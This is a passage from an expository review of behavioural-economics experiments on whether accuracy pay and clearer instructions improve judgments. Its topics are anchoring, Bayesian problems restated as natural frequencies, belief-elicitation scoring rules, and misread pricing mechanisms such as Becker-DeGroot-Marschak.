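The evidence on pay itself is weaker than four matching results might suggest, because only two of the experiments compared paid and unpaid people. In the other two, everyone first answered without an incentive, then got both a chance to win a prize and an invitation to revise their answer. No group reconsidered without a prize, so the invitation alone might have changed people's estimates. Of the two paid-versus-unpaid comparisons, one had only 57 participants. In the larger one, the effect of pay differed depending on whether people knew which way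 to adjust, but the difference was barely significant (p ≈ 0.046). That experiment also doesn't rule out a small benefit from pay when people don't know the direction. The 95% interval for that effect runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.25 standard deviations, which includes a gain as large as the pooled one on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

People can move away from an anchor without becoming more accurate. They can overshoot, and two groups with different anchors can converge on the same wrong number. If both groups estimated the Mississippi's length at 3,000 miles, the anchoring index would be zero, but every estimate would be 680 miles too high.

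### A hint or a clearer instruction

Telling people which way to adjust gives away part of the answer. Unlike an ordinary instruction, telling them that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles requires some knowledge of its length. It also improves some answers without improving the reasoning, since a person who was going to say 900 now has to choose a higher number. In the experiment with ten questions, the anchoring index averaged 0.32 when students knew the direction and 0.51 when they did not. Simmons and colleagues suggest that much of this difference may come from preventing adjustments in the wrong direction.

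This limits the method's usefulness. An employer who wants an estimate of next year's sales can't tell the forecaster whether last year's figure is too high or too low, because that is much of what the employer wants to find out. But pay also has a larger effect when people are certain of the direction without being told. Participants worked out from what they already knew that *Seinfeld* began before 2005 and that the highest human temperature is above normal.

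An extreme anchor can make it obvious which way to adjust, but it can also cause larger errors. On six of the eight questions in the experiment with 127 students, unpaid estimates were significantly further from the truth after an absurd anchor than after a believable one. Simmons and colleagues adjusted for these initial estimates and still found that pay had more effect after absurd anchors. But someone who chose an absurd anchor to make a bonus work would be paying to reduce errors that the anchor had caused.

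A better example of a clearer instruction is a warning about anchoring, because it describes the error without revealing anything about the answer.

### Larger replications of the warning

Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the train-station experiment three times, with 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. As a warning, they told participants about an estate agent who misprices a house because she is thinking of the last one she valued. They then asked participants not to rely too much on the first information that came to mind, and to adjust their estimates to be as accurate as possible. On questions with self-produced anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and reduced it in the third. It had no significant overall effect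 on either kind of question across all 599 people.

Other replications had similar results. *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) reports three replications with 657 people in total. They found robust anchoring but no evidence that it depended on warnings, a second task that occupied people's attention, or how much people enjoy thinking. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, also lists a failed 2021 attempt to show that warnings increase adjustment from anchors people produce themselves.

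These failed replications undermine the claim that warnings help, which originally rested on 48 people. They also weaken Simmons and colleagues' account, though less so. People usually know which way to adjust from an anchor they produced themselves, so a warning that made them try harder should have moved their estimates. Perhaps reading a paragraph about estate agents doesn't make people try as hard as being paid does. None of the replications varied pay, so accuracy incentives could still help.

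Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) challenge the model more directly in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They reasoned that if people move steadily away from an anchor and stop too soon, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to it. In four experiments with 898 people, time limits made no detectable difference to anchoring. The researchers concluded that people don't adjust in only one direction and may move away from an anchor and then back towards it, as Simmons and colleagues had argued people sometimes do.

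Only one of the four experiments, though, both told people the direction and produced anchoring. In it, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after learning whether each was longer or shorter than a given figure. Rivers with high anchors were about as long as those with low ones, but the average estimate for them was 1,567 kilometres higher, so substantial anchoring remained even when people knew which way to adjust.

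But the time limit mostly made people answer fewer questions, and barely changed how long they spent on each river. Those without a limit took a median of 266 seconds over 30 rivers, or about 9 seconds each. Those with a limit took 124 seconds, and most answered only 12 to 17 questions, or about 7 to 10 seconds each. In another of the experiments, with 368 people, the limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds without increasing anchoring. But the researchers hadn't told anyone which way to adjust, so Simmons and colleagues would expect extra thought to make little difference there.

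Selective accessibility theory also has problems. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of its central findings. A main argument for the theory was once that paying people did not reduce anchoring, but people's uncertainty about which way to adjust could explain that just as well.

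## Bayesian problems restated as counts

Restating a probability problem as counts makes the same facts easier to use, whereas telling people which way to adjust from an anchor gives them a new fact. In the screening question from Nairobi, 1% of women have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women test positive. In counts, 10 out of every 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. The task is to work out how many of the women who test positive have cancer.

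| Step | With percentages | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Find the healthy women | 100% − 1% = 99% | 990, already stated |
| Find those who are ill and test positive | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | 8, already stated |
| Find those who are healthy and test positive | 99% × 9.6% ≈ 9.5% | 95, already stated |
| Add up the positive results | 0.8% + 9.5% = 10.3% | 8 + 95 = 103 |
| Divide | 0.8 / 10.3 ≈ 7.8% | 8 / 103 ≈ 7.8% |

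Counts remove the first three steps and leave one addition and one division. A reader can also safely ignore the base rate of 10 ill women in 1,000, because the counts of 8 and 95 already reflect it.

Psychologists call these figures natural frequencies, meaning counts from one group that is split into smaller groups without rescaling. Other whole numbers don't help readers as much. Suppose a leaflet states that 10 out of 1,000 women have cancer, that 800 out of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and that 96 out of 1,000 healthy women do too. The 800 and the 96 are both out of 1,000, so the reader still has to adjust them for how rare cancer is.

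### How much counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that people evolved to learn from cases encountered one at a time, and that percentages are too recent an invention to suit how they think. They tested 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, the formula for such problems. Each student attempted 15 problems in two versions, a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right to the nearest percentage point and the student's written working showed a valid method. The researchers paid students for taking part but not for accuracy.

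Students solved 16% of the problems when the figures were percentages and 46% when they were counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also wrote short versions that gave only the two figures needed for the final division. In the short percentage version, 10.3% of women test positive, and 0.8% have cancer and test positive. Students solved 28% of these problems, compared with 50% when the two figures were counts (103 and 8 out of 1,000). Both short versions need one division, so the number of steps can't explain the 22-point gap. Whole numbers may be easier to handle, or actual women may be easier to picture. The question also changed, from the probability that one woman has cancer to the number of women in a new group who have it.

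Later studies found a smaller benefit on average. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of research, published in full in 2017. According to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), the meta-analysis found that 24% of people solved such problems when they were stated in counts, compared with 4% when they were stated in percentages. Counts therefore raised the success rate sixfold, but about three in four people still got the answer wrong.

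Counts also help with harder problems and help people other than psychology students. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015), medical students worked on four harder problems, with complications such as a second test or a third possible disease. They answered 7% correctly with probabilities and 45% with counts. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (2015), management students and executives got 20% right with percentages and 39% with counts. Patients seem to benefit less. *Natural Frequencies Do Not Foster Public Understanding of Medical Test Results* (Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2016) concluded that counts help at most a fifth of patients and health service users.

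Tree diagrams add to the benefit of using counts. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021), 42% of answers were right when participants read the counts as text, and 60% when they saw them in a tree diagram that splits the whole group into branches. With probabilities instead of counts, 6% were right with text and 22% with a tree. The median time for a correct answer fell from about ten minutes with probabilities in text to just over four with counts in text, and to under three with a tree of counts.

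### Why most people still fail

One common mistake is to divide the right number of cases by the wrong total. In the short count version of the cancer problem, this means answering 8 out of 1,000 instead of 8 out of 103. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found errors of this kind in 22% of answers to the short count problems. Another mistake is to give the test's detection rate as the answer, which confuses the share of ill women who test positive with the share of women testing positive who are ill. This accounted for 15% of answers to the full percentage problems and 8% of answers to the full count problems.

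Weber and colleagues suspected that many people never use the counts. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in counts and one in probabilities, and asked them to write down their calculations. In one problem, 10 out of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin, and all 10 have fresh needle pricks, as do 190 of the 99,990 people who aren't addicted. So 10 of the 200 people with needle pricks, or 5%, are addicted. But in 49% of the count problems, students turned the counts back into probabilities, such as 0.01% and 0.19%, which brought back the multiplications that the counts had made unnecessary.

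| Students received | Students calculated with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Counts | Probabilities | 9% |
| Probabilities | Counts | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |

Weber and colleagues blame the students' schooling. German textbooks mostly solve such problems with probabilities, and people often stick to a familiar method when an easier one is available. Some students may also think counts aren't proper mathematics. The experiment didn't test either explanation. Because students chose their own method, the table also can't show how well the converters would have done with counts. Mathematical ability doesn't seem to explain the choice. Students on the most demanding teaching course solved 50% of the problems and the rest solved 21%, but the two groups used counts about equally often.

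The wording may have encouraged students to convert. Count problems usually ask for an answer in the form "__ out of __", whereas Weber and colleagues asked for a proportion, so that students could answer either way. Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, found that counts helped only when the question matched the form of the data and the solution took a single mental step. The benefit can also vary between problems that look alike. In Regensburg, counts raised success on the heroin problem from 22% to 51%, but only from 19% to 22% on a problem about drunk drivers.

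Even among students who stuck with counts, 39% failed, so conversion is only part of the explanation. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, found that people's ability and inclination to think analytically predicted success with counts as well as with probabilities. If counts triggered an effortless, evolved ability, as one view holds, these skills should matter less. The findings fit better with the rival view that counts make it easier to see which group is part of which, but people still have to reason about the groups.

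Counts may also make people slightly too sure of themselves. In the online survey reported in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023), counts doubled accuracy but raised confidence a little, perhaps because the problems looked shorter and easier.

### Paying for accuracy as well

If counts make an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable with some effort, an accuracy incentive should improve accuracy more with counts than with percentages. Brase (2009) varied both the incentive and the number format in *How different types of participant payments alter task performance*. He gave 704 undergraduates at the University of Missouri one problem about university admissions. In the percentage version, 10% of applicants were accepted, all of whom had passed an interview, and 20% of rejected applicants had also passed. In the count version, 10 out of 100 applicants were accepted,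 and 18 of the 90 rejected applicants had also passed. An applicant who passed the interview therefore had a 10 in 28 chance of being accepted, or about 36%.

Some students received course credit and others a flat $5. A third group received $9 for a right answer and $3 for a wrong one. Some versions of the problem included a picture of 100 applicants, and in one of these the students had to mark the accepted applicants and those who had passed. The table shows the share of correct answers, with 41 to 52 students in each cell.

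| Version | Course credit | Flat pay | Accuracy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| Percentages with a picture | 28% | 27% | 40% |
| Counts | 24% | 29% | 55% |
| Counts with a picture | 40% | 33% | 66% |
| Counts with a picture to mark | 55% | 44% | 63% |

Compared with flat pay and problems stated in percentages, the accuracy incentive alone raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and counts alone raised it by 25. Together they raised it by about 51 points, 20 more than the two separate gains combined. Brase tentatively concludes that incentives help most on moderately difficult problems, as Camerer and Hogarth's framework predicts.

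The extra 20 points are uncertain. A rough 95% interval calculated from Brase's figures runs from −2 to 43, so the two gains might just add up. The pattern also depends on how one measures improvement. The accuracy incentive multiplied the odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) by about 2.4 with percentages and 2.9 with counts. Pay may therefore help by a similar factor in both versions but produce few extra right answers where almost nobody succeeds without it. However, only two students on flat pay and four with the incentive solved the percentage version without a picture, which is too few to tell whether the factors are similar.

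The number of extra right answers matters most to someone deciding whether to pay bonuses. The incentive added about 5 right answers per 100 people when problems used percentages and 26 when they used counts. It also cost little, since students in the incentive group earned an average of $5.84, compared with $5 for those on flat pay.

The incentive seems to have increased effort. Across all five versions, 38% of students on flat pay gave the wrong answer of 10%, a figure they could copy from the problem, compared with 23% of those with an accuracy incentive.

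Brase randomly assigned students to versions of the problem but not to payments. He recruited the credit group from introductory psychology and the two cash groups from different sets of other introductory lectures, so the students with an incentive may have been better at such problems anyway. The evidence for an effect of counts is therefore stronger than the evidence for an effect of pay. Differences between groups of students can be large. In a 2006 experiment by Brase and two colleagues, students at leading universities scored about 20 points higher than students at a regional one, and students paid in cash scored about 20 points higher than those who received course credit. In 2009, however, the flat-pay group did no better than the credit group.

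The incentive's effect on count problems looks large compared with the uncertain gain in Nairobi on the version with counts, but the Nairobi study tested the effect of raising a bonus rather than introducing one.

### Three kinds of clearer instructions

"Clearer instructions" can mean a better statement of the rules, data in an easier form, or a lesson in how to solve the problem. For the cancer problem, a better statement of the rules might explain that the question is about the share of women with positive tests who have cancer, not the share of women with cancer who test positive. None of these experiments tested this explanation alone. The count versions usually reworded the question too, so part of their benefit may come from clearer wording.

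The evidence mainly supports putting the data in an easier form, which shifts work from the reader to the writer. Whoever writes "95 of the 990 healthy women" has to multiply 990 by 9.6% and know how common the disease is among the people who will read it. If the same test is used in a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, the figure of 8 out of 103 becomes badly misleading. Of 1,000 patients in that clinic, 80 would be ill and test positive and about 86 would be healthy and test positive, so a positive result would mean a 48% chance of illness. A reader who has only the original counts must convert them back into rates before she can work this out.

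Someone who has learned to turn percentages into counts could deal with either clinic. The Regensburg students who did this unprompted got 53% right, compared with 13% for those who kept to probabilities, so the conversion seems promising to teach. But they chose the method themselves, so their success doesn't show that teaching it would work as well for others. Brase's marking exercise was closer to a lesson, because it told students what to draw and in what order. On flat pay, 44% of students who marked the picture succeeded, compared with 33% of those given a finished one. With an accuracy incentive, the figures were 63% and 66%, so the drawing steps didn't appear to help students who had that incentive.

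## Explaining a scoring rule: the belief-report experiments

Instructions can also explain how answers earn money. Paying for accuracy is hard when the answer is a probability, because a single outcome can't show whether it was right. If someone puts the chance of rain at 30% and it rains, she may still have judged well. Researchers therefore often use a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment from the reported probability and what then happens.

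Some simple scoring rules reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability q wins a prize with probability q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. If she believes the event has a 60% chance, then by her own estimate an honest report wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time and a report of 100% wins 60% of the time, so she should exaggerate.

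Under the binarized quadratic rule, she wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. If her true belief is p, her overall chance of winning is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, the squared distance between report and belief, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. When she believes the event has a 30% chance, reporting 30% gives her a 51% chance of winning if it happens and a 91% chance if it doesn't, or 79% overall. Reporting 50% gives her a 75% chance either way. Misreporting by 20 points lowers her chance of winning by only 4 points.

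An older quadratic rule varied the amount of money paid, which gave cautious people a reason to shade their reports towards 50% to even out their earnings. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed varying the chance of winning a fixed prize instead. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of the same prize should then report honestly, whatever her attitude to risk. The new rule performed better than the old one in their experiments, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same in a close replication.

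### Known probabilities, reported wrongly

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether knowing these payoffs makes people more honest. Because researchers can't normally check a belief, they asked students at the University of Pittsburgh about a probability that was already on the screen. In each of ten rounds, students saw a red urn and a blue urn and read the chance, such as 3 in 10, that a random draw had picked the red one. They then used a slider to report that chance. The experimenters told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning an $8 prize.

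Five groups of about 60 students differed only in what other information they received. The group with full numbers read how the rule worked, saw their chance of winning under each outcome as they moved the slider, and after each round saw the chance they had earned. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The table shows how often reports differed from the stated probability.

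| What students learned besides the assurance | All reports wrong | Wrong when the answer was 50% | Wrong when it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% | Of all reports in the previous column's cases, wrong and shifted towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full numbers | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Full numbers and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Nothing | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
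| Chance earned, after each round: rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| Chance earned, after each round: rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% |
| A description of the rule without numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |

Students who saw the full numbers made nearly twice as many errors as those who had only the assurance. Only 15% of those who saw the numbers were right in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those given the assurance alone. Few of these errors came from accidentally misplacing the slider. Wrong reports were off by an average of 17 points, and the pattern held when Danz and colleagues ignored errors of up to 5 points.

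The additional errors were largely systematic. When the answer wasn't 50%, the full numbers raised the share of reports shifted towards 50% from 5.8% to 28.3%. The share shifted towards the nearer end of the scale rose from 10.8% to 17.2%, but chance could explain that difference.

The group that received feedback started out as accurate as the group given only the assurance, but became less accurate as it learned what its reports had earned. Danz and colleagues take this as confirmation that payoff information pulls reports towards 50%, but the table supports only part of that claim. In the last two rounds, 27.5% of this group's reports on the off-centre probabilities shifted towards the nearer extreme, three times as many as shifted towards 50%. Learning about the payoffs made these students less accurate, but not mainly by making them more cautious.

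The numbers also affected harder judgments. After the first report, students saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and updated their estimates. Among students with full numbers, 33% of the updated estimates were more than 15 points from the correct answer, compared with 25–28% in most of the other groups. When the correct answer was well away from 50% but not close to certainty, students with full numbers reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for students without them.

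### A weak penalty, misread payoffs or hedging

One explanation is that lying costs too little. Under the rule, a 17-point error lowers the chance of winning the $8 prize by about 3 percentage points, which is worth roughly 23 cents. Only two of the ten rounds counted, and only one of the three guesses in each, so the expected loss per guess was between one and two cents. But students without the numbers faced the same penalty and made fewer errors. The penalty is also the same for errors in either direction, so it can't by itself explain a shift towards 50%. A penalty this small does, however, allow other motives to determine what students report.

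The numbers on the screen were one source of such a motive. A student who knew that the chance of red was 80% could report 80% and win 96% of the time if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue. Moving the slider to 70% changed these chances to 91% and 51%. Giving up 5 percentage points to gain 15 looks attractive, even though the loss applies four times as often as the gain.

Replacing the quadratic formula with another wouldn't remove this temptation. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, slides on their experiments at Ohio State University, Healy and Kagel point out that any smooth rule that rewards honesty must have the same asymmetry. If someone believes an event is 80% likely, lowering her report slightly must raise her payoff if the event doesn't happen by about four times as much as it reduces her payoff if it does, because otherwise 80% wouldn't be her best report.

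Students could accept the bargain because they misread the payoffs, as people also do in some pricing tasks, or they could accept it knowingly as a hedge. Their comments after the experiment suggest that both happened. One student wrongly thought that a 75% chance either way was the best way to make the most money. Another described being averse to risk and preferring 75% whichever urn came up. However, students who avoided risk in separate choices between gambles and sure payments were no more likely to misreport. Ordinary risk aversion gives no reason to misreport under this rule, so students who hedged would have to dislike unequal chances specifically.

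The calculator helps separate the two explanations because it shows students that an honest report has the highest overall chance of winning. With it, errors on off-centre probabilities fell from 52.8% to 39.8% (p = 0.056), and students no longer erred towards the centre more than towards the extreme. From these figures, Danz and colleagues roughly attribute 38% of the original errors to the task itself, 25% to students' failure to combine the two chances, and 37% to something else about the incentives. The 25% may be too low, because students with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made fewer errors with the calculator, so some of the others may have misunderstood the correct figure it gave them.

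To remove any confusion about reporting beliefs, Danz and colleagues asked another 162 people to choose among 11 pairs of tickets. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue one, each with its own chance of winning, and participants knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% or 30%. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the probability was 20%, 51% of people chose a more even pair than the best one and 20% chose a less even pair. When it was 30%, the figures were 38% and 19%. So the payoffs attract people to the middle even when nobody asks for a belief. But these participants had no calculator and no advice about the best choice, so the result doesn't show how many were hedging and how many had misjudged the odds.

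People may also favour the middle of any scale. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) reached this conclusion in their own experiment after ruling out hedging and faulty incentives. This habit can't explain the Pittsburgh result, because students who saw no numbers used the same slider and did not favour the middle.

Other payment methods have the same problem. When Danz and colleagues explained the older quadratic rule in numbers to an online sample, false reports rose from 25.6% to 39.2%. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, which compares a person's report with a randomly drawn chance of winning. Participants spent the same time on the task either way, and Sun attributes the errors to misunderstanding. In the Nairobi experiment, by contrast, a large bonus led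 participants to spend more time but improved their accuracy little.

### A confidence gap that disappeared

A pull towards the centre can change a study's conclusions. In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men entered competitions more often than equally capable women, partly because the men were more confident. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with students who added two-digit numbers and then reported their chance of ranking first in a group of four.

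Among students who didn't see the payoff numbers, women put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed equally well. Among those who saw them, the gap was 4 points and no longer significant. A researcher who studied only the second group would have concluded that men and women were equally confident, and that confidence did not help explain who competed.

The comparison uses groups of 74 and 68 students. The two gaps differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 8, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison is better evidence of the potential damage from a biased report than of the actual damage.

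### Later tests and Gneezy's criticism

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. That makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way.

Healy and Kagel tested other people and found far fewer errors. Their participants typed a number after seeing the binarized rule's payoffs, a different payment method, or only the assurance. When the correct answer was 60%, 97% of individuals got it right with the binarized payoffs on screen and 92% with the assurance alone. For a coin flip, the figures were 85% and 94%.

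Healy and Kagel also had participants work in pairs, and read the pairs' chat messages for signs of manipulation. Among 61 pairs paid by the binarized rule, 18 either experimented with the payoff display or entered something other than the belief they had stated, compared with none of the 31 pairs without payoff details. Most of this happened on questions the pairs found hard. One pair began with an estimate of 90, noticed that 100 seemed to offer a higher chance of winning, and entered 100. They conclude that people are mostly confused rather than trying to game the rule.

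Their easy questions are a weak test of the Pittsburgh finding, though. The correct answer for a coin flip is already at the centre, 50%, and a 60% answer is only 10 points away. Danz and colleagues estimated that reports moved 29% of the way to the centre when the known probability was 20% or 80%, and half as far when it was 30% or 70%.

High accuracy also doesn't show that the payoffs caused it. Healy and Kagel paid another group using the simple formula that rewards exaggeration. On the 60% question, 90% of individuals still answered 60%, although answering 100% would have given them a better chance of winning. Many people seem to report an obvious answer honestly under almost any rule.

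The screens may explain part of the disagreement. Healy and Kagel note that the Pittsburgh slider made exact answers harder to enter and that the known probability may have been displayed too small. Neither problem can explain the effect of the numbers, since all the Pittsburgh groups used the slider and saw the probability. But changing payoff figures could easily distract people more on one screen than on another. Healy and Kagel ran another online experiment, with about 100 people in each of five versions, and concluded that the results depend on the interface.

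The economist Uri Gneezy, who also worked on the Nairobi experiment, argues more broadly in *Experimental methods* (2026) that economists' pursuit of theoretical rigour has led to schemes so complicated that they create errors of their own. He sees the same problem in measures of risk-taking. When people fill in a list of ten choices between gambles, women and men often appear equally cautious, but when each person makes only one of those choices, women are clearly more cautious. He suggests that simple questions without accuracy incentives are sometimes a useful alternative.

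The Pittsburgh experiment supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Students who saw no numbers could still win $8 for accuracy, so their better reports show that explaining an incentive in detail can make reports less accurate. No group worked for flat pay, so the experiment can't show how students would have reported without the prize. Gneezy cites the finding that a biased perception of the incentives caused the errors. That explanation appears in the working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020). The published article also leaves open the possibility that some students understood the incentives and preferred to hedge.

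Direct comparisons with flat pay give mixed results. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* found that flat pay took the least time and was as accurate on average as the binarized rule and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism when researchers supplied the probabilities. But when people reported their own beliefs, flat pay led to the most answers of exactly 50%, which may mean that some hadn't thought about the question. Less-educated participants were more accurate under the two complicated schemes, the opposite of what one would expect if complexity mainly harmed people who find numbers hard. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that both of these schemes took significantly more mental effort than unpaid introspection.

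### Keeping the details back

Experimenters who leave out the payoff numbers can expect reports that are at least as accurate, and the Pittsburgh evidence suggests they will be much more accurate. The instructions are also shorter, and experimenters can still truthfully tell participants that honesty pays best. Few participants seem to mind the omission. When Danz and colleagues offered the details at the end, only one of 60 students asked for them.

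But the experimenter then loses much of the reason for using a scoring rule, which is to make honesty worthwhile for people who understand what they stand to gain. Participants who don't know the payoffs have to trust her that honesty pays. In Pittsburgh, 70% of students given only the assurance said they knew how their reports affected their pay, compared with 83% of those given full numbers. The experimenter also has to withhold feedback about earnings, because errors in the group that received it reached the level of the full-numbers group within four rounds.

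An experimenter's assurance is less credible to participants who have learned to distrust researchers. Economists generally forbid lying to participants but allow some omissions. Gneezy defines deception more broadly, to include true statements that a speaker expects to create a false belief. The assurance could come close to deception in his sense if an experimenter relied on participants to imagine that a wrong answer would cost them far more than a cent or two.

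An experimenter can withhold less about the scoring rule and still keep most of the accuracy. One Pittsburgh group read that the computer would draw two random numbers. If the urn was red, they would win with a report above the smaller number; if it was blue, with a report below the larger one. This gives the same chances as the quadratic formula, and a determined student could work them out. Only 24.5% of this group's reports were wrong. Healy and Kagel likewise recommend explaining the method in the instructions and keeping it off the screen where people decide.

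Sometimes a simpler question makes secrecy unnecessary. In the 2007 study of competition, students earned $1 for correctly guessing their rank. Anyone can understand that rule, and it gives students no reason to hedge. But the experimenter learns only which rank a student thinks most likely, not whether she is 40% or 90% sure of it.

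## Pricing and ranking tasks that participants misread

The Pittsburgh students often misreported a probability that was already on their screens. Cason and Plott (2014) ran the same kind of test with prices in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*. They gave each of 245 people a card that could be exchanged for $2 and asked them to name a selling price. The best price to name was $2, but only 17% of participants came within five cents of it.

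Participants sold a card worth $2 through the pricing version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. The seller names a price, and a random draw sets an offer. If the offer is higher than her price, she sells the card and receives the offer. Otherwise she keeps the card. If she names $3 and the offer is $5, she receives $5, the same as if she had named $2. But if the offer is $2.50, she keeps the $2 card and misses out on 50 cents. If she names $1, she might have to sell the card for $1.50. Naming $2 avoids both losses, because she then sells exactly when the offer is worth more than the card.

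### Mistaking the mechanism for an auction

Participants tended to ask for too much. They also asked for more when the highest possible offer was higher, although this limit, which ranged from $4 to $8, has no bearing on the best price. It would matter in a first-price auction, where people trade at the price they name. A seller who thinks she will receive her own price should ask for more than $2, accepting a lower chance of a sale in return for a profit. If every offer from zero to a limit of M dollars is equally likely, she will expect a price of b to bring her an average profit of

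(b − 2) × (1 − b/M),

which is greatest when b = 1 + M/2. She should therefore name $3 if the limit is $4, and $5 if it is $8. Under the real rules, these prices cost her an average of about 13 cents and 56 cents. If the card and the offers were worth ten times as much, she would simply ask for ten times as much.

The prices fit this misreading but don't prove it, because someone who picked a number at random between zero and the limit would also name higher prices when the limit was higher, averaging $2 with a limit of $4 and $4 with a limit of $8. After feedback and another attempt, the share of people naming a wrong price fell only from 83% to 69%.

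Cason and Plott also challenged a common explanation for why people who own an object usually demand more for it than others will pay. Many economists attribute this gap to a dislike of giving up what one has. But a seller who asks $4 for a $2 card only because she misunderstood how she will be paid looks just as attached to it. Cason and Plott concluded that mistakes can "masquerade" as unusual preferences.

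### A gap between buyers and sellers who understood

In a reply, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether the gap disappears among people who understand the mechanism. In 2014, they had 139 students act as either buyers or sellers, first of a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs and then of a box of chocolates. Students said whether they would trade at each of 21 listed prices, from 0 to 20 francs, instead of naming their own price. The screen showed the outcome of each choice. The students then had to work out their own payoff at every price. They earned 2 francs for getting all 21 right at the first attempt, and could not continue until they had corrected any mistakes.

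On the card, 71% of the Zurich students made the best choices, compared with 17% in Cason and Plott's study. A looser definition of a right answer explains little of this difference, because counting every price within 50 cents of $2 would raise Cason and Plott's figure only to 23%. The list probably helped, because someone asked whether she would sell an 8.50-franc card for 9 francs is unlikely to misunderstand what she would receive. But the Zurich students also saw their payoffs on the screen and came from a different population, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the list.

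The researchers then looked at the chocolates, without knowing how much each student valued them. They divided the students into the 81 who had priced the card correctly and worked out every payoff on the first attempt, and the 58 who had failed at least one of these checks.

| Students | Average buying price (francs) | Average selling price (francs) | Gap (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.78 | 8.62 | 3.84 |
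| Passed every check | 4.63 | 7.65 | 3.02 |
| Failed at least one | 5.00 | 9.91 | 4.91 |

The gap between sellers' asking prices and buyers' offers can occur without misreading, though misreading may widen it. Sellers who failed a check asked for about 2 francs more than those who passed, a difference just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.054). *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler, 2015) also reports a failed replication of a 2005 study by Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler, who suggested that confusing procedures cause the gap.

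In the checks, 29 of the 41 students who mispriced the card worked out all their payoffs correctly at the first attempt. They would have passed a comprehension check that covered only payoffs, even though they had not made the best choices.

### Lotteries with the risk removed

A larger dispute about misreading concerns prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. People typically value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than its average of $22.50. The pattern reverses when the $25 is a loss. People also tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. Economists often treat these patterns as preferences about risk, but they could also be mistakes in working out what a gamble is worth.

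Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate the two explanations by removing the risk. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. The lottery version paid the contents of one box chosen at random. The "mirror" version paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Someone who dislikes risk can reasonably value the lottery below $22.50, but valuing the mirror at any other amount than $22.50 is a mistake.

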